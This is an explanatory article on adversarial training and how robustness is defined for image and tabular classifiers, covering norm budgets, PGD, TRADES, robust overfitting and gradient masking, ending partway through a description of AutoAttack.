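# Adversarial training and domain-specific definitions of robustness in machine learning

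## What it means for a model to be robust

Adversarial training is a way of making machine-learning models harder to fool. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its decision rule from example data, and anyone who can alter its inputs may be able to alter its decisions. Adversarial training fits the model to altered inputs chosen to do as much damage as an assumed attacker could. The aim is robustness, which loosely means that the model's answers hold steady when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Computer scientists developed the method on photographs and handwritten digits, and have since tried it on loan applications, card payments and malicious software. An exact definition of robustness is harder to carry over from one of these uses to the next than the loose one.

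### An altered photograph and an altered loan application

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, then classified it as a gibbon. They shifted each pixel value up or down by .007, in the direction that, to a first approximation, most increased the network's error. A shift of .007 matched the smallest bit of an 8-bit image file, which is too little for anyone to see. A 2017 survey, *Adversarial Examples*, reprints the original and altered pictures.

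This counts as a fault because, as Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned, a change too small for an image file to record should make no difference to the label. An 8-bit file discards everything below 1/255 of the range from dark to bright. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which gave adversarial examples their name, rests on the same expectation that a small perturbation cannot change what kind of object a picture shows. GoogLeNet is now outdated, but the definition is still used. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also explains the idea with a panda and places the altered picture at a very small mathematical distance from the original.

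Robustness is harder to define for a loan application. In *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019) describe a bank customer whose application a model is set to reject, and who fills in false details to get the money. Inflating the salary might work, but a loan officer is likely to check it. Lying about the number of pets is safer. If the model has learned an accidental link between pets and repayment, a large change to that number could reverse the decision without making anyone at the bank suspicious.

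A "small" change to the panda image is one people can't see, and most people can confirm for themselves that the picture looks untouched and still shows a panda. In the loan application, a "small" change is one unlikely to prompt a check, and only an expert can judge the figures. The meaning of "same answer" also depends on the task. If a customer lies, the bank wants its rejection to stand however large or small the lie, because the customer is no better able to repay than before. But a real pay rise, even a modest one, can be a good reason to approve the loan.

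### Attackers, distances and budgets

An *adversarial example* is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. To study such inputs, researchers need a *threat model*, a set of stated assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists three possible goals: lowering the model's confidence, causing any wrong answer, or forcing one particular answer. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's parameters, its training data and the details of any defence, to black-box, where the attacker can only submit inputs and collect outputs, with grey-box in between. The panda attack was white-box because computing the directions requires the network's gradients. A loan applicant wants one particular answer, approval, and will rarely have access to the bank's model.

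Attacks on photographs and loan forms differ most in the attacker's capability. An attacker may change every pixel of a photograph, but much of a loan form is beyond the applicant's control. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) uses the German Credit dataset, whose records have 20 fields, and treats four of them as fixed, including age and credit history. It also assumes that a human investigator would mainly look at ten of the 20. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, likewise limit their attacks to fields that applicants can alter. The *feasible set* consists of the altered inputs that an attacker in a given domain could actually submit.

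For images, researchers usually replace the feasible set with a distance, which they measure with a norm. The changes to an input form a list r, with one number per coordinate. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of these changes. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The L∞ norm is the size of the largest change. All three belong to the family ‖r‖ₚ = (Σ|rᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), where p = 1 gives L1, p = 2 gives L2, and L∞ is the limit as p goes to infinity.

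Suppose that the original input is (10, 20, 30), and compare two ways of altering it.

| Altered input | Changes | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 18, 32) | 1, −2, 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| (10, 20, 33) | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first alteration is larger under L1, the second is larger under L∞, and the two are equal under L2. A *norm ball* is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, and the *budget*, written ε, is the limit on the attacker's change. An L∞ budget of 2.5 allows only the first alteration, while an L1 budget of 4 allows only the second.

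A budget that is tiny in L∞ can also be large in L1. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so changing each by .007 gives an L1 distance of about 1,054. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to this kind of accumulation. They argued that networks behave much like weighted sums, so thousands of invisible changes, all chosen to push the output in the same direction, add up to a large change.

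Even for images, researchers have to decide how large the budget should be. For the panda, it was the smallest change the image file could record, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed .25 on the same scale, which is more than sixty times as large. They justified this by arguing that MNIST pixels amount to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read the altered digits.

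None of the three norms depends on which coordinate changes. Moving the −2 in the example from the second number to the first leaves the norms at 5, 3 and 2. This does little harm with pixels, but it makes the measurement meaningless if the three numbers stand for salary, age and pets. Ballet and colleagues therefore multiply each change by a weight, meant to reflect how likely an expert is to check that field, before they take the norm. They compared their attack with DeepFool, an older one that looks for the smallest change that gives a different answer. On the German Credit data, their changes were larger on average than DeepFool's in plain L2 (0.344 against 0.21) but about half as large after weighting (0.039 against 0.076). Their attack was also less reliable, fooling the model 94 per cent of the time, while DeepFool always did. The weights are the weak point, because Ballet and colleagues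 based them on each field's correlation with the outcome, as a stand-in for expert opinion, instead of getting them from loan officers.

Another option is to measure the effort an attacker needs to change an input, instead of the distance between the original and the changed input. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) groups the fields of a loan application by how hard they are to change. The email address and the hour of the application are in the group that takes negligible effort, while income and outside credit scores have their own groups. The attacker's budget can then be set as an amount of money.

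A model's *clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly, and its *robust accuracy* is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack. The two can differ widely. In MNIST experiments from 2014, a network with ordinary training classified about 99 per cent of clean digits correctly, but only 10.6 per cent of digits altered by the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack. After adversarial training, robust accuracy rose to 82.1 per cent and clean accuracy was still about 99 per cent.

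The qualification "under a stated attack" matters because accuracy under one attack does not guarantee the same accuracy under others. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarially trained network got 82.1 per cent of altered digits right under one attack. When they made the altered digits with the original network instead, the trained network got 80.4 per cent right. The second attack did slightly more damage even though it used no knowledge of the trained network.

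### Freiesleben and Grote's four parts

In everyday speech "robust" describes a single thing, such as a person who seldom falls ill or a reliable coffee machine. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that this is too loose for machine learning, and that a claim of robustness has to specify four things:

- the *target*, which is whatever should stay stable;
- the *modifier*, which is whatever changes;
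- the *domain*, which is the range of changes under consideration (their term, not to be confused with a domain of application such as lending or medicine);
- the *tolerance*, which is how far the target may move.

A target is robust to a modifier if no relevant intervention on the modifier, within the domain, moves the target by more than the tolerance. As an inequality, d(T, Tₘ) ≤ α for every setting m in the domain, where T is the target in its original state, Tₘ is the target once someone has set the modifier to m, d measures the difference between them and α is the tolerance. One setting that breaks the inequality is enough to defeat the claim. The photograph and the loan fill in the four parts like this:

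| Part | Altered photograph | Altered loan application |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The label "panda" | The refusal of a customer who could not repay |
| Modifier | The pixel values | What the customer enters on the form |
| Domain | Every image within .007 of the original in L∞ | Entries that are possible, that the customer controls and that would survive a check |
| Tolerance | None for one picture; for a whole test set, a stated drop in accuracy | The losses from wrongly approved loans that the lender will accept |

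Using the middle column requires only the network and the picture, while using the right-hand column requires knowing which documents the bank asks for, what its staff verify, and how much a bad loan costs.

Tolerance gets the least attention of the four, but by this definition a model is neither robust nor fragile until someone sets it. Whether the MNIST network is robust, for example, depends on whether a fall from about 99 to 82 per cent is acceptable. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less movement in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters emails from fraudulent academic publishers. Tolerance also depends on whether people check the model's outputs. In an example from Serban and colleagues, a bank employee double-checks every output of a credit model, so the model can be sensitive to adversarial examples and still be safe to use.

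### One measure or many

Freiesleben and Grote offer a general definition of robustness whose details can differ between fields. They argue that the right range of changes and the right tolerance depend on the context of use, and that a universal range makes little sense because every model does worse under some conditions. Some researchers measure robustness with a *common metric*, one measure applied unchanged to models with different uses. Others want each domain to have its own *robustness criterion*, a statement of what must stay stable, under which changes, in which setting and within what tolerance.

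A common metric makes results comparable. Serban and colleagues complained in 2018 that most papers tested on different datasets and models, which made it very hard to compare methods. Fixed benchmarks have since eased the problem for images. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, consider image-style tests a poor fit for finance, but they credit RobustBench and ARES, two public benchmarks for image models, with showing the value of fixed protocols and open comparison. If two groups attack their models with the same method and budget on the same images, a difference in scores reflects a difference between the models, and a third group can build on the better one.

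Whoever writes a domain-specific criterion for robustness also chooses the attacker the model is tested against, and may choose one that the model happens to withstand. The domain-specific measures are not well tested either. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), researchers had proposed several ways to measure whether a change to tabular data would escape notice, but had not checked them against human judgement or compared them with one another. The experiments in that paper use plain L2 distance instead.

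Those who favour domain criteria object that scores can be comparable and still measure the wrong thing. Zeng and colleagues point out that every field in a financial record has a meaning. An amount must be positive, an instalment must follow from the terms of the loan, and a borrower cannot change a credit bureau's files. A norm ball around a loan record includes many records that break these rules, and a lender can reject those before running the model. In their experiments, the choice of evaluation protocol could change which type of model performed best.

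Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, build on Freiesleben and Grote and find the definition "small change in, small change out" too abstract to use for testing. They compare two similar medical systems that both use convolutional networks (a common design for image models) to detect disease. The first analyzed slides of kidney tissue, where tampering was a plausible risk, and its evaluation used six adversarial attacks. The second looked for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its evaluation involved no attacker. Its developers trained it on patients from Shenzhen and also tested it on patients from the United States. A good result on the first test is little evidence of a good result on the second. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) sets a corresponding rule for auditors, who should limit any conclusion about robustness to the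 domain and conditions they assessed.

Defenders of a common metric can accept most of this and still argue that models which do well on the shared test usually do well on the tailored one, so the test that is easier to run can replace the harder one. Evidence from within a single domain is mixed. Niewzwaag and colleagues found that adversarial training of credit models transferred well between gradient-based attacks, but only weakly to salt-and-pepper noise, a cruder corruption that doesn't require gradients. Tamponi and colleagues would keep shared benchmarks as a source of initial trust before deployment and build domain-specific standards on top of general ones.

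Much of the disagreement is therefore empirical and depends on how often models rank the same under a common test as under the attacks that people in a given domain could really carry out. A separate criterion may add little beyond expense when the rankings match closely, but when they don't, a lender who buys the model ranked highest on the common test may be buying the wrong one.

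## How min-max adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a model a low average loss, where the loss is a number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Adversarial training has the same aim for inputs altered as harmfully as the threat model allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote that goal as a minimum over a maximum:

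min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is an input and y is its correct label;
- θ is the list of model parameters, which training can adjust;
- δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make;
- L is the loss of the model with parameters θ on the altered input x + δ;
- E is the average over all the pairs (x, y) that the model could meet, for which a training set stands in.

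The defender minimizes the loss by choosing parameters that keep it low even under the attacker's maximum, which is the allowed change that raises the loss most. If the value of the whole expression is close to zero, almost no input has an allowed change that fools the model, no matter which attack someone tries. This is a stronger claim than resistance to known attacks, but nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network.

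The formula also uses the same label y for x and x + δ, which is correct only if no change in S alters the right answer. This condition holds for invisible changes to a picture of a panda, but not for a loan application if S includes a real pay rise.

### From robust optimisation to neural networks

Mądry and colleagues traced the formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation later built on the same form. For example, the cheapest delivery plan for the measured travel times may miss its deadlines if the roads are slightly slower, so a planner might prefer the plan that is cheapest under the worst travel times within a stated range, known as an uncertainty set.

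Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, applied this to neural networks by defining an uncertainty set around each training input. Finding the worst point in each set was intractable, so they approximated it by taking a single step in a direction that increases the loss. The direction depends on the norm. Under L∞, every coordinate moves by the maximum allowed amount, ε, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient (the slope of the loss along that coordinate). This is FGSM, x + ε·sign(∇ₓL), so Goodfellow and colleagues' earlier training method is a special case of this approach. Under L2, the step follows the gradient. Under L1, it can change just the coordinate with the steepest slope, and Shaham and colleagues made a network misclassify some handwritten digits by altering one pixel.

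Shaham and colleagues found that training with L∞ steps on MNIST raised clean accuracy from 99.09 to 99.33 per cent. The trained network also correctly classified about 80 per cent of 1,203 altered digits that had all fooled the original network. But the researchers had made those digits by attacking the original network. When they attacked the trained networks directly, they again used only the one-step method.

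Training against a one-step attack, FGSM, turned out to be too weak. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with FGSM on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It classified 95.1 per cent of the test images correctly under FGSM but none under an attack that took several smaller steps. FGSM produces such a narrow range of altered images that a network can learn to resist only those. The problem is milder at small budgets, because the loss is then often close to linear across the allowed set and one step lands near the worst point.

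### One training step

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner maximum. For an L∞ budget, one training step on a batch of images goes as follows.

1. Move each image to a random point within ε of the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any pixel that has gone beyond ε to the edge of the allowed range. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack has taken K steps.
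4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the altered images and the original labels, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss.

Steps 2 and 3 together are the PGD formula:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here xᵗ is the altered image after t steps, and Π is the projection, which moves a point to the nearest point in the allowed set. (The method is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) For an L∞ ball, the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and α = 2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, with K = 7. If a pixel starts 3 above its original value and its gradient stays positive, it moves to 5, 7 and then 9 above that value, and the projection brings it back to 8. If the gradient changes sign along the way, the pixel reverses direction, which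 cannot happen in a one-step attack.

PGD can stop at a local maximum, a point with a higher loss than its neighbours but not the highest in the set. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart, but their losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a model that resisted PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that the restarts could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss.

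Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training. An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and every PGD step adds another such pair, so K steps multiply the work by about K + 1. Shaham and colleagues' single step doubled the work, seven steps make it eight times as much, and the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST make it 41 times as much. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold. Other researchers have since reduced the computation by using fewer attack steps or reusing gradient calculations.

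### Why training can use the gradient at the worst input

Step 4 treats the altered image like an ordinary training image. This looks like a mistake, because the worst alteration depends on the parameters and the gradient does not include that dependence. After the update, the attacker would choose a different δ.

The justification is a theorem that the mathematician John Danskin published in 1967. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over δ in S. Suppose that S is compact (for changes to a fixed number of pixels, this means bounded and including its own edge), that g is differentiable in θ, and that its gradient varies continuously with θ and δ. If exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

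∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*)

so the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient with the worst input held fixed. The reason is that the attacker is already at the maximum. After a tiny change in θ, adjusting δ gains the attacker so little that it does not affect the slope.

Neural networks do not meet all of these conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero, where the loss is not differentiable. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) instead uses a more general version of the theorem, which covers functions with kinks as long as their slopes stay bounded.

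A more serious failure is that PGD does not find the true maximum, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem "does not strictly apply". Mądry and colleagues responded by applying the theorem to a smaller region around the point PGD finds, within which that point is the maximum. The update then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, but this may be worth little if the loss there is far below the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example in which the inner loss is max(x′, 0)² for x′ between −1 and 1. The worst input is x′ = 1, but the loss is flat at zero for every negative x′. If the attack settles on the flat part, the gradient is zero and training does not change the parameters.

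The formula also requires the worst input to be unique. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and two altered inputs have losses of 5 + a + 2b and 5 + a − 2b. At a = b = 0, they tie at 5. The gradient for the first input is (1, 2), so a step of 0.1 against it moves the parameters to a = −0.1 and b = −0.2. The first loss drops to 4.5, but the second rises to 5.3, so the worst-case loss increases. Averaging the two gradients gives (1, 0), and a step of 0.1 against this average lowers both losses to 4.9.

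Mądry and colleagues overlooked the case where several worst inputs tie. They claim in their appendix that moving against the gradient at any worst input lowers the worst-case loss, but their proof shows only that moving along the gradient raises it. With a tie, both directions can raise it. Latorre and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the right direction depends on all the worst inputs together, and they proposed approximating it from a finite collection of them, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) recounts. The version of Danskin's theorem in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) also involves all the worst inputs. When the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the parameters, the valid slopes of the worst-case loss are all the weighted averages of the gradients at the tied inputs.

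Exact ties are probably rare, but near-ties can cause similar problems when the step is not tiny, and the restart experiment found many distant points with almost equal losses. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Support for the shortcut therefore comes more from experience with particular networks than from the theorem.

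### The linear case

For a linear model, the inner maximum can be computed exactly. Let the score be w·x + b, with one weight in w for each input coordinate, and let the label y be +1 or −1. The *margin*, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model classifies x correctly and increases as the score moves further to the correct side of zero.

A change δ alters the margin by the sum of the terms y·wᵢ·δᵢ. Under an L∞ budget the attacker may choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The most harmful choice is the full ε with the sign opposite to y·wᵢ, which lowers the margin by ε|wᵢ|. Adding up all the coordinates gives

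worst margin = y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 inputs. If the average absolute weight is 0.01, then ‖w‖₁ is 30.72. With ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the margin falls by 30.72 × 8/255, or about 0.96. An image with a margin of 0.5 ends up on the wrong side, and one with a margin of 2 stays correct.

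Random changes of the same size move the margin far less. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker picks the sign of each change by coin toss, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically moves by about 0.017. This is why a model can tolerate a lot of random noise and still fail against an attacker who knows the weights.

For a linear model, FGSM finds the most harmful perturbation exactly, so Goodfellow and colleagues could train the model against its true worst case without a search. The logistic loss, for example, becomes log(1 + exp(−(worst margin))). The new term in the margin resembles L1 weight decay, a standard penalty on the total size of the weights. But because the term is inside the loss rather than added to it, it has little effect on examples that the model already classifies with a wide margin.

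The penalty depends on the norm. An L2 budget lowers the margin by ε times the L2 norm of the weights, and an L1 budget lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight. Each choice of norm therefore pushes training towards a different kind of model, and it also changes which attacks are efficient. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) confirms that no L∞ attack on a linear model beats FGSM, but finds that following the gradient itself, scaled by its L2 norm, causes nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

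### The conflict between clean and robust accuracy

The small rise in clean accuracy that Shaham and colleagues reported disappeared once attacks became stronger. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, a wide network with ordinary training classified 95.2 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.3 per cent for the same design with PGD training. These networks are now old, but it is still unclear whether better training could recover the lost accuracy or whether the loss is unavoidable.

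Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a data model in which the trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first feature equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Every other feature is almost pure noise, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that is a tiny distance η from zero, on the side of the correct label.

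With 10,000 of these weak features and η = 0.03, each feature is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is centred three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for one that uses only the first feature.

Now suppose an attacker can change each feature by 0.06, or 2η. Shifting every weak feature against the label moves the centre of the average from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and the classifier's accuracy drops from over 99 per cent to under 1 per cent. A change of 0.06 barely affects the first feature, which is always +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses it alone scores 95 per cent with or without the attack.

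Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model any classifier with a clean error rate of e has a robust accuracy of at most 19e. Clean accuracy of 99 per cent therefore allows at most 19 per cent robust accuracy, and 96 per cent allows at most 76. The factor of 19 comes from the 95 to 5 odds that the first feature points to the right label. After the attack, an ordinary example's first feature still points to the right label but its weak features point to the wrong one, so it looks just like a rare clean example of the other class whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same answer, and the ordinary examples are 19 times as common. More data would not help, because the limit holds even for a classifier that knows the distribution perfectly.

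Photographs may not behave like this. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples, adversarial training sometimes raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, because it worked like extra training data. The benefit shrank as the samples grew, and on the full datasets clean accuracy fell. These results fit the theory but do not prove that it explains the drop. They also acknowledged a counterexample, since people seem to recognise objects both accurately and robustly, although machines score higher than people on some benchmarks.

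Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the network's limited size rather than from the data. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD training reduced clean accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in their smaller CIFAR-10 network, but by only 7.9 in a version with layers ten times as wide. Very small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every input.

Zhang and colleagues gave an even simpler example of conflict between clean and robust accuracy. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches each time the input moves a distance ε. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but its robust accuracy is zero because an attacker with budget ε can always push an input into a stretch with the other label. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets 50 per cent on both measures, so it counts as more robust. Yet the perfect classifier still gives the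 correct label after the push. Its answer is counted as an error because the ball of allowed changes reaches into the other class, which breaks the assumption that y holds throughout S. A smaller allowed set would remove the conflict. The conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' model also depends on the budget, since an attacker who can move each feature by much less than η cannot reverse the average. Any claim that the conflict is inherent therefore needs to specify the set of allowed changes.

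Whether robustness and accuracy must conflict was still an open question in 2026. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) uses simple cases to examine when a conflict should arise. It concludes that a model with robustness below one half gets worse on noisy inputs as its clean accuracy improves. This can be checked for two classes if robustness means the chance that noise leaves an answer unchanged, whether the answer was right or wrong. With a robustness of 0.4, a model that is right on 60 per cent of clean inputs is right on 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48 per cent of noisy ones. At 90 per cent clean accuracy, it is right on only 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42 per cent of noisy ones. Training a badly chosen model for longer can therefore be counterproductive. But the result depends on noise turning some wrong answers into right ones,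 which a deliberate attacker would never do, so it adds little support for the claim that adversarial training must reduce accuracy.

### TRADES and robust overfitting

Zhang and colleagues' practical response was to let the developer choose the balance. They split robust error into two parts: natural error, the share of clean inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them over. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

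min over θ of E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output for the clean input and x′ is any input within the budget. The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second penalises a difference between the clean answer and the answer under attack, regardless of the correct label, and 1/λ is the weight of that penalty. PGD training has no such weight because its loss compares the correct label only with the model's output on the worst input.

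At the original image the two outputs are identical, so the second term is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, which gives the attack no direction to move in. Zhang and colleagues therefore change the attack by adding a very small amount of random noise to the image before the first step.

The budgets were 0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1. The results are percentages.

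| 1/λ | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 | 99.4 | 91.1 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 | 99.2 | 95.7 |

On CIFAR-10, moving from the top row to the bottom one raised robust accuracy by 24 points but lowered clean accuracy by almost 10. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point, probably because the task is easier. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, reports the same pattern on two sizes of network for a different training method with its own setting. Which row to choose depends on how much loss of clean accuracy the application can tolerate.

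Because the second term needs no labels, TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) extends this idea to try to reduce the conflict between robustness and accuracy. It first trains an ordinary model, uses that model to label extra images, and then trains the robust model to match those labels under attack.

Much of the wide margin by which TRADES first seemed to beat PGD training came from when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with PGD training and measured robust accuracy on test images throughout. It peaked at 56.8 per cent shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), then fell to 48.6 per cent by the end of training, even though the loss on the altered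 training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this *robust overfitting*. It is surprising because large networks trained in the ordinary way usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get worse, as training continues.

Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6 per cent for TRADES, from a model saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its score also fell, to 49.4 per cent. They found that PGD training, stopped at its best point, matched TRADES and virtually every other improvement on PGD training that they examined. They chose the best point using the test images, which slightly inflates the result. A developer would have to use separate validation images.

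The decline also occurred on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where robust accuracy under an L∞ budget of 4/255 fell from a peak of 37.3 per cent to 14.5 per cent by the end of training. Rice and colleagues tried the usual remedies, such as penalising large weights, blanking out parts of images, and blending pairs of images together. None worked better than stopping training early. Extra unlabelled data sometimes did, though the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

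Stopping time alone can account for a difference of eight points between two training methods, so a developer comparing them needs to know when each run stopped, as well as the attack and the budget.

### The template and the norm ball

The min-max formula allows S to be any set of changes, though a norm ball is the most common choice. Shaham and colleagues wrote that this uncertainty set could depend on the problem. As an example, they suggested that if natural images occupy a thin curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values, the attacker could be restricted to moving along that surface. Tsipras and colleagues used norm balls throughout, but called the choice of the right set "a domain specific question".

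Researchers have already used other sets for S in the formula. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* trains against several norm balls at once, because good results with one kind of ball are evidence only about that kind. A chapter of Robey's thesis replaces the ball with learned models of natural variation in images. For a loan application, S could be the feasible set.

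The allowed set is easy to change in the min-max formula, but adapting the algorithm can be hard. At each step, PGD finds a direction that raises the loss, moves the input in that direction, and returns it to the allowed set if it has left. With an L∞ ball, PGD only needs to take the sign of the gradient and clip each coordinate, which is much of the ball's appeal. If a loan record must have a whole number of dependants and an instalment that matches the amount borrowed, clipping each field separately can produce an invalid record. The attack then needs a different projection or a different kind of search. When the applicant has only a few options, the program can try them all and find the exact maximum.

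The choice of set also shapes what a network learns. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network used only 3 of its 32 filters. Each of the three had become a threshold that removed any pixel below a certain brightness. Because the digits are mostly black or white, and a change of at most 0.3 cannot lift a dark pixel above a high enough threshold, this is a good defence against the L∞ ball used in training. It would do nothing against an attacker who can turn a few black pixels fully white.

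## CIFAR-10 and the norm bound as a common measure

The best case for a common metric comes from CIFAR-10, a task with no practical use of its own, in which models sort tiny photographs into ten classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. Of these, 98 are tested on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The standard attack and the images are the same for all 98, so a reader can compare a network from 2018 directly with one from 2024. Before this shared test existed, researchers repeatedly published defences that appeared to work but did not.

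### Eight levels of brightness

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. The model labels each one as an airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck. An image file stores each of a picture's 3,072 colour values as a whole number from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright). A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, or about 3 per cent of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128.

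Each value has 17 options (unless it lies close to 0 or 255), so a typical image has about 17^3,072 allowed versions, too many to check. Robust accuracy is therefore measured by searching for versions that the model misclassifies, and a search that misses them makes a weak model look robust.

### Defences that hid their gradients

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) lists five earlier defences that stronger attacks later broke. A common cause of such failures is *gradient masking*. PGD and similar attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can stop them by making the gradient useless, even if all the altered images that fool the network still exist.

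Multiplying a network's outputs by a constant can make PGD fail without making the network more robust. Suppose a network gives each class a score, and "cat" correctly leads "dog" by 2 with no other class in contention. The gradient of the usual classification loss is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong answer, here about 12 per cent. If every score is multiplied by 100, the order of the classes stays the same for every image, so the same alterations fool the network. But the lead grows to 200, the probability of the wrong answer falls to around 10⁻⁸⁷, and a computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the network appears almost immune to it.

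In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on some form of masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, using *adaptive attacks*, which are designed against a particular defence. For example, if a defence rounds the pixel values before classifying the image, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, but the attacker can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there and then test the result on the real model.

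Masking can also arise by accident during adversarial training. Gowal and colleagues trained a large network with MART, a method that treats misclassified training images differently from correctly classified ones. The network classified 71.08 per cent of test images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, which would have been a record at the time, but 60.63 per cent under a stronger set of attacks.

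### What AutoAttack runs

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 to give researchers a strong test with no settings to choose. It combines four attacks:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself during the search.
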